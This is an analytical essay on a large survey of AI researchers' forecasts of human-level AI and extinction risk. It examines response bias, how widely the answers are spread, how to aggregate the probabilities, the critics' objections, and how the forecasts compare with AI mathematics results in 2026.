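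The vague invitation also helped. Of the roughly 15,700 people who did not take part, only 492 opened the survey and left without answering. The other 97% never saw a question, so they can't have been put off by one, although some may have recognised AI Impacts by name. On Mitchell's point about junior people, Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome. A larger share of senior respondents would not have changed that result much, though it might have improved what Mitchell called the "wisdom" behind the answers, which the survey could not measure.

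These checks are good evidence about the median but weaker evidence about the spread, because two groups can share a median of 5% while one is far more divided than the other. They also can't show the views of people who didn't take part because they rejected the premise, as the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich did after reading the questions. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and those who responded expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. About one in ten of the researchers were women, so the range of answers would probably have been only slightly narrower if women had responded as often as men.

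## Does the spread justify dismissing the risk or worrying about it?

The spread of answers alone doesn't justify either dismissing the risk or being alarmed by it. A sceptic can argue that experts who differ by a factor of a hundred don't know the risk, so there is no reason for alarm, while a worried reader can argue that alarm is the only sensible response if even the experts can't rule out catastrophe. Both are trying to draw a definite view of the risk from ignorance about it.

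### The case for dismissal

The argument for dismissal is strongest for dates. HLMI will arrive in only one year, if it arrives at all, and respondents' forecasts for it lie decades apart, so most of them will probably be far off. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such different answers limit how many respondents "can be close to the truth". In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace says more bluntly that the experts "must each be fairly inaccurate on average". A sceptic can then ask why the middle of many poor guesses should be more reliable than any one of them.

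The range can be far wider for extinction. In an online discussion of a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, Vasco Grilo pointed to the forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran. Specialists' and superforecasters' answers on extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even after he left out seven people who answered exactly zero. Grilo argued that the 2026 survey made opinion look too uniform, but he didn't call the forecasts worthless. Someone else in the discussion thought extremely broad answers were a reason to improve the questions, which is a much milder conclusion than dismissal.

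Grace and colleagues reply that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate, as it has been in other settings. Whether that holds here depends on the kind of error people make. Suppose each answer is the true date plus an error b that everyone shares, plus a personal error of typical size s that is independent of everyone else's. The typical error of the average of n answers is then:

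√(b² + s²/n)

With 1,000 respondents and personal errors of about 20 years, the personal part of the average's error shrinks to 0.6 years. But a shared error of 15 years stays at 15 years however many people answer. The spread reflects only the personal errors (s), not the shared error (b), so how closely respondents agree doesn't show whether their average is accurate.

A sceptic needs evidence that researchers share an error, and disagreement isn't evidence of that. The effects of question wording are more damaging than disagreement because they move the whole average. The argument from disagreement is also weaker for probabilities than for dates, because humanity's survival wouldn't show whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate. Still, researchers have access to much the same public evidence, so when their estimates differ a hundredfold, some of them are probably weighing it badly.

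### What the critics objected to

Few of the survey's critics based their arguments on the spread of answers. Grace and her colleagues, who ran the survey, made that argument most clearly. The critics in Scientific American objected to the survey's questions, funding and sample, and most of their objections would apply equally if all 2,778 respondents had answered 5%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis" and noted that nobody asked them to back up their predictions. He is very likely right. Grace and colleagues estimate that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, and only about 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

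Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, higher than the overall median of 5%. The 9% isn't necessarily the better estimate, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. But it makes it harder to argue that the 5% comes only from people who hadn't considered the matter.

Dietterich also complained that respondents had to assume for some questions that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. This is true of the question about long-run outcomes, but the three questions about extinction or disempowerment did not require that assumption, and their medians were no lower.

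Émile Torres, of Case Western Reserve University, raised a different objection, saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", according to the news site BreezyScroll. The article cites research from 2012 that found experts' long-term predictions about AI no more accurate than the public's. This objection is stronger than one based on the spread, because a poor track record can reveal errors that experts share. But it supports a lower estimate of the risk only if experts tended to overestimate the risk in the past, and a poor record of predicting dates can't show that they did.

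### If the answers are worthless

Suppose the critics are completely right and the answers carry no information about the risk. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of these answers if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of these answers if it isn't)

If the answers are worthless, they are equally likely in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay where they were. Someone who put the risk at 0.01% or 20% before reading the survey should keep the same estimate afterward. A person who concludes from the experts' ignorance that the risk must be tiny is relying on some other reason. That reason may be a good one, such as a general distrust of long chains of reasoning about unprecedented disasters, but they would have to defend it directly.

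If the answers are unreliable, they don't support the 5% figure either. Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" in the AI Impacts FAQ and thinks more dedicated analysis would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

There is a further reason not to treat 5% as the field's estimate. When answers lie far apart, the single number depends heavily on how we combine them. Take two experts, one who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 10%. Their ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is 5.05%. Another common method is to turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product:

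√[(0.001/0.999) × (0.1/0.9)] ≈ 0.0105

Turned back into a probability, that is about 1.04%, roughly a fifth of the arithmetic mean. For experts who nearly agree, the choice of method hardly matters:

| The two experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 6% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1% and 9% | 5% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.04% |

Both methods are defensible, and the choice between them depends on why we think the experts differ. If one expert is right and we have no idea which, we should give each a 50% chance, and the result is 5.05%. If instead both are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, something near 1% makes more sense.

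Answers of 0% cause more trouble. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so an analyst has to replace it with some small number, and the respondent's answer gives no basis for choosing one. If three experts say 5% and a fourth says 0%, replacing the zero with 0.01% gives a combined estimate of 1.1%, but replacing it with 0.0001% gives 0.35%.

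The same problem appears in the 2023 results without any unusual method, since a writer can quote the median of 5% to calm people or the mean of 16.2% to alarm them.

### The case for concern

Kelsey Piper, writing for Vox, saw the survey as a reason for concern. She noted that disagreement among experts is "hardly unusual in the sciences", but thought the most reasonable reading was that machine-learning researchers don't know whether powerful AI will be wonderful or catastrophic. She wrote that even the best-regarded of them are "radically uncertain about where all of us are headed".

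That fits the timelines and the full range of outcomes better than it fits extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance is fairly confident that it won't happen. A 5% forecast scores 0.0475 on the measure of personal uncertainty used earlier, p(1 − p), which is about a fifth of the maximum. Many respondents were unsure how good or bad the future would be, but most leaned towards good.

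In the preprint, Grace and colleagues concluded more carefully that the variation in answers shows there "isn't strong evidence understood by all experts" that a catastrophe is either certain or implausible. They left the sentence out of the journal version, but it is a reasonable inference. If every researcher knew and accepted a decisive argument, the answers should have bunched near 0% or 100%. The qualifier "understood by all experts" is necessary because some researchers might have a decisive argument that the others haven't heard or don't accept, and the answers would still be scattered.

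Grace's main argument depends even less on the spread. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she writes that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. The answers show that it is false. The respondents don't need to be good forecasters for this, because a survey is a good way to find out what researchers believe even if it may be a poor guide to the future of AI. Grace told reporters, in remarks that BreezyScroll carried, that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" matters more than the exact percentage.

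This argument holds despite Dietterich's and Torres's objections, and its modest form holds despite the low response rate. About 1,020 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts had working addresses for 18,459 researchers, so even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered 0%, more than 5% of the group would still hold that view. Grace's stronger claim, that most researchers see a real risk, requires assuming that the respondents were fairly typical.

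Other surveys also found such views, though the numbers vary. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey of researchers who study language processing, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

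The argument removes one reason for feeling safe, but it is not evidence that the danger is large. Giving a disaster a 5% chance does not necessarily mean someone is worried about it, and a majority of those asked attributed people's concerns about AI risk largely to misunderstandings.

Whether we should act on a risk that researchers can't rule out depends partly on how bad the outcome would be. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains why some researchers give so much weight to unlikely existential catastrophes. People can learn from most accidents and build better safeguards, but nobody can do so after one of these. With about 8 billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million deaths on average, before counting anyone who would have been born later.

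This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on the disagreement. It would be just as strong if every expert had said 0.1%. It also needs a reason to take this danger more seriously than the many other disasters to which someone could assign a small made-up probability, and it has to weigh the downsides of the precautions. Grace replies to that last point that doing nothing is a bet too, since a government that rushes a technology is guessing about its benefits and harms, just as one that regulates it is. She's right that guessing is unavoidable, but that doesn't mean a 16-minute survey provides the best guess available.

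The spread does matter when deciding whether to do more research. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2%. If all experts say 5%, we should take the precaution, and more research may not change our minds. If half say 0.1% and half say 10%, the average is still above 2%, which favours the precaution, but we could skip it if research showed that the low group was right. Grace and Dietterich come close to agreeing on the need for research. She calls for urgent, more dedicated analysis, and he told Scientific American that "we need to fund research to carefully assess each risk and benefit".

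### How the forecasts have fared

Some of the 2023 survey's forecasts, most strikingly those about mathematics, can already be compared with events. Of the 39 narrow tasks, respondents expected AI to take longest to solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals came next, at 22 years, or about 2045. The forecast for writing a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list was around 2030, according to AI Impacts.

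In the journal version, Grace and colleagues say that respondents expected the bestseller 20 years before either mathematical milestone. By the preprint's dates, the gap was about 20 years for the unsolved problem and 15 for the theorems.

The mathematics came much sooner. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose model had settled a prominent open problem in geometry about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model produced the proof autonomously when the company tried it on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Later that year, OpenAI released further results on long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October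 2026).

For the unsolved-problem milestone, respondents had to imagine an AI that receives a list of such problems and solves one "without more input from humans". The May result fits that description well, if the problem is famous enough to count. The theorem milestone requires an AI to come up with publishable theorems itself and prove them routinely, so a model that solves problems people have already posed hasn't clearly met it.

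It is harder to say when AI could write a bestseller, since books reach the list for many reasons besides their quality. But no plausible date would make the forecast gap right, because AI would have had to be able to write a bestseller in 2006, 20 years before it solved the unsolved problem.

One early success wouldn't prove a forecast wrong, because a 50% chance by 2050 leaves some chance for 2026. But Benjamin Todd found evidence of a wider error in the same direction when he scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but also expected too little. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

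Todd's results support Torres's distrust of forecasts, but the forecasts did not fail in the direction Torres expected. In January 2024 Torres suggested that the raised hopes for AI might be disappointed and that the field might enter another "winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. The results also weaken the case for relying on superforecasters instead of the survey. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts. Superforecasters have the better general record, but they did worse than the experts on recent AI progress.

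The 2023 dates for research and mathematics were probably too late, and nearly everyone made the same kind of mistake, so averaging the answers could not remove it. It would be wrong, however, to correct the HLMI forecast by the same amount. If the May result counts, the unsolved problem was solved about 24 years early, and moving the HLMI date of 2047 24 years earlier gives 2023, the year of the survey. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks such as wiring a new house, which respondents expected in about 2040. Rapid progress in proofs is little evidence of progress in wiring. The aggregate forecast also put the unsolved problem three years after HLMI, so respondents misjudged the order of events as well as the dates.

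None of this settles the probability of extinction. Most of the questions about catastrophe set no time limit, so an earlier date for HLMI doesn't directly change those answers. It could matter more for the question about the next 100 years. Suppose a respondent gave HLMI an 80% chance of arriving in time to cause a disaster within that period, and gave extinction from HLMI a 5% chance. If HLMI were now certain to arrive in time and nothing else changed, the 5% would rise to 6.25%. A larger change would require another assumption, such as that faster progress leaves too little time to make AI safe, which may be true but isn't tested by a proof in geometry.

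The extinction forecasts are almost impossible to score so far. If the risk were spread evenly over 100 years, someone who put it at 5% would give humanity about a 99.85% chance of surviving the first three years, and someone who put it at 0.1% would give about 99.997%. Humanity's survival to the end of 2026 is therefore almost no evidence for one forecast over the other.
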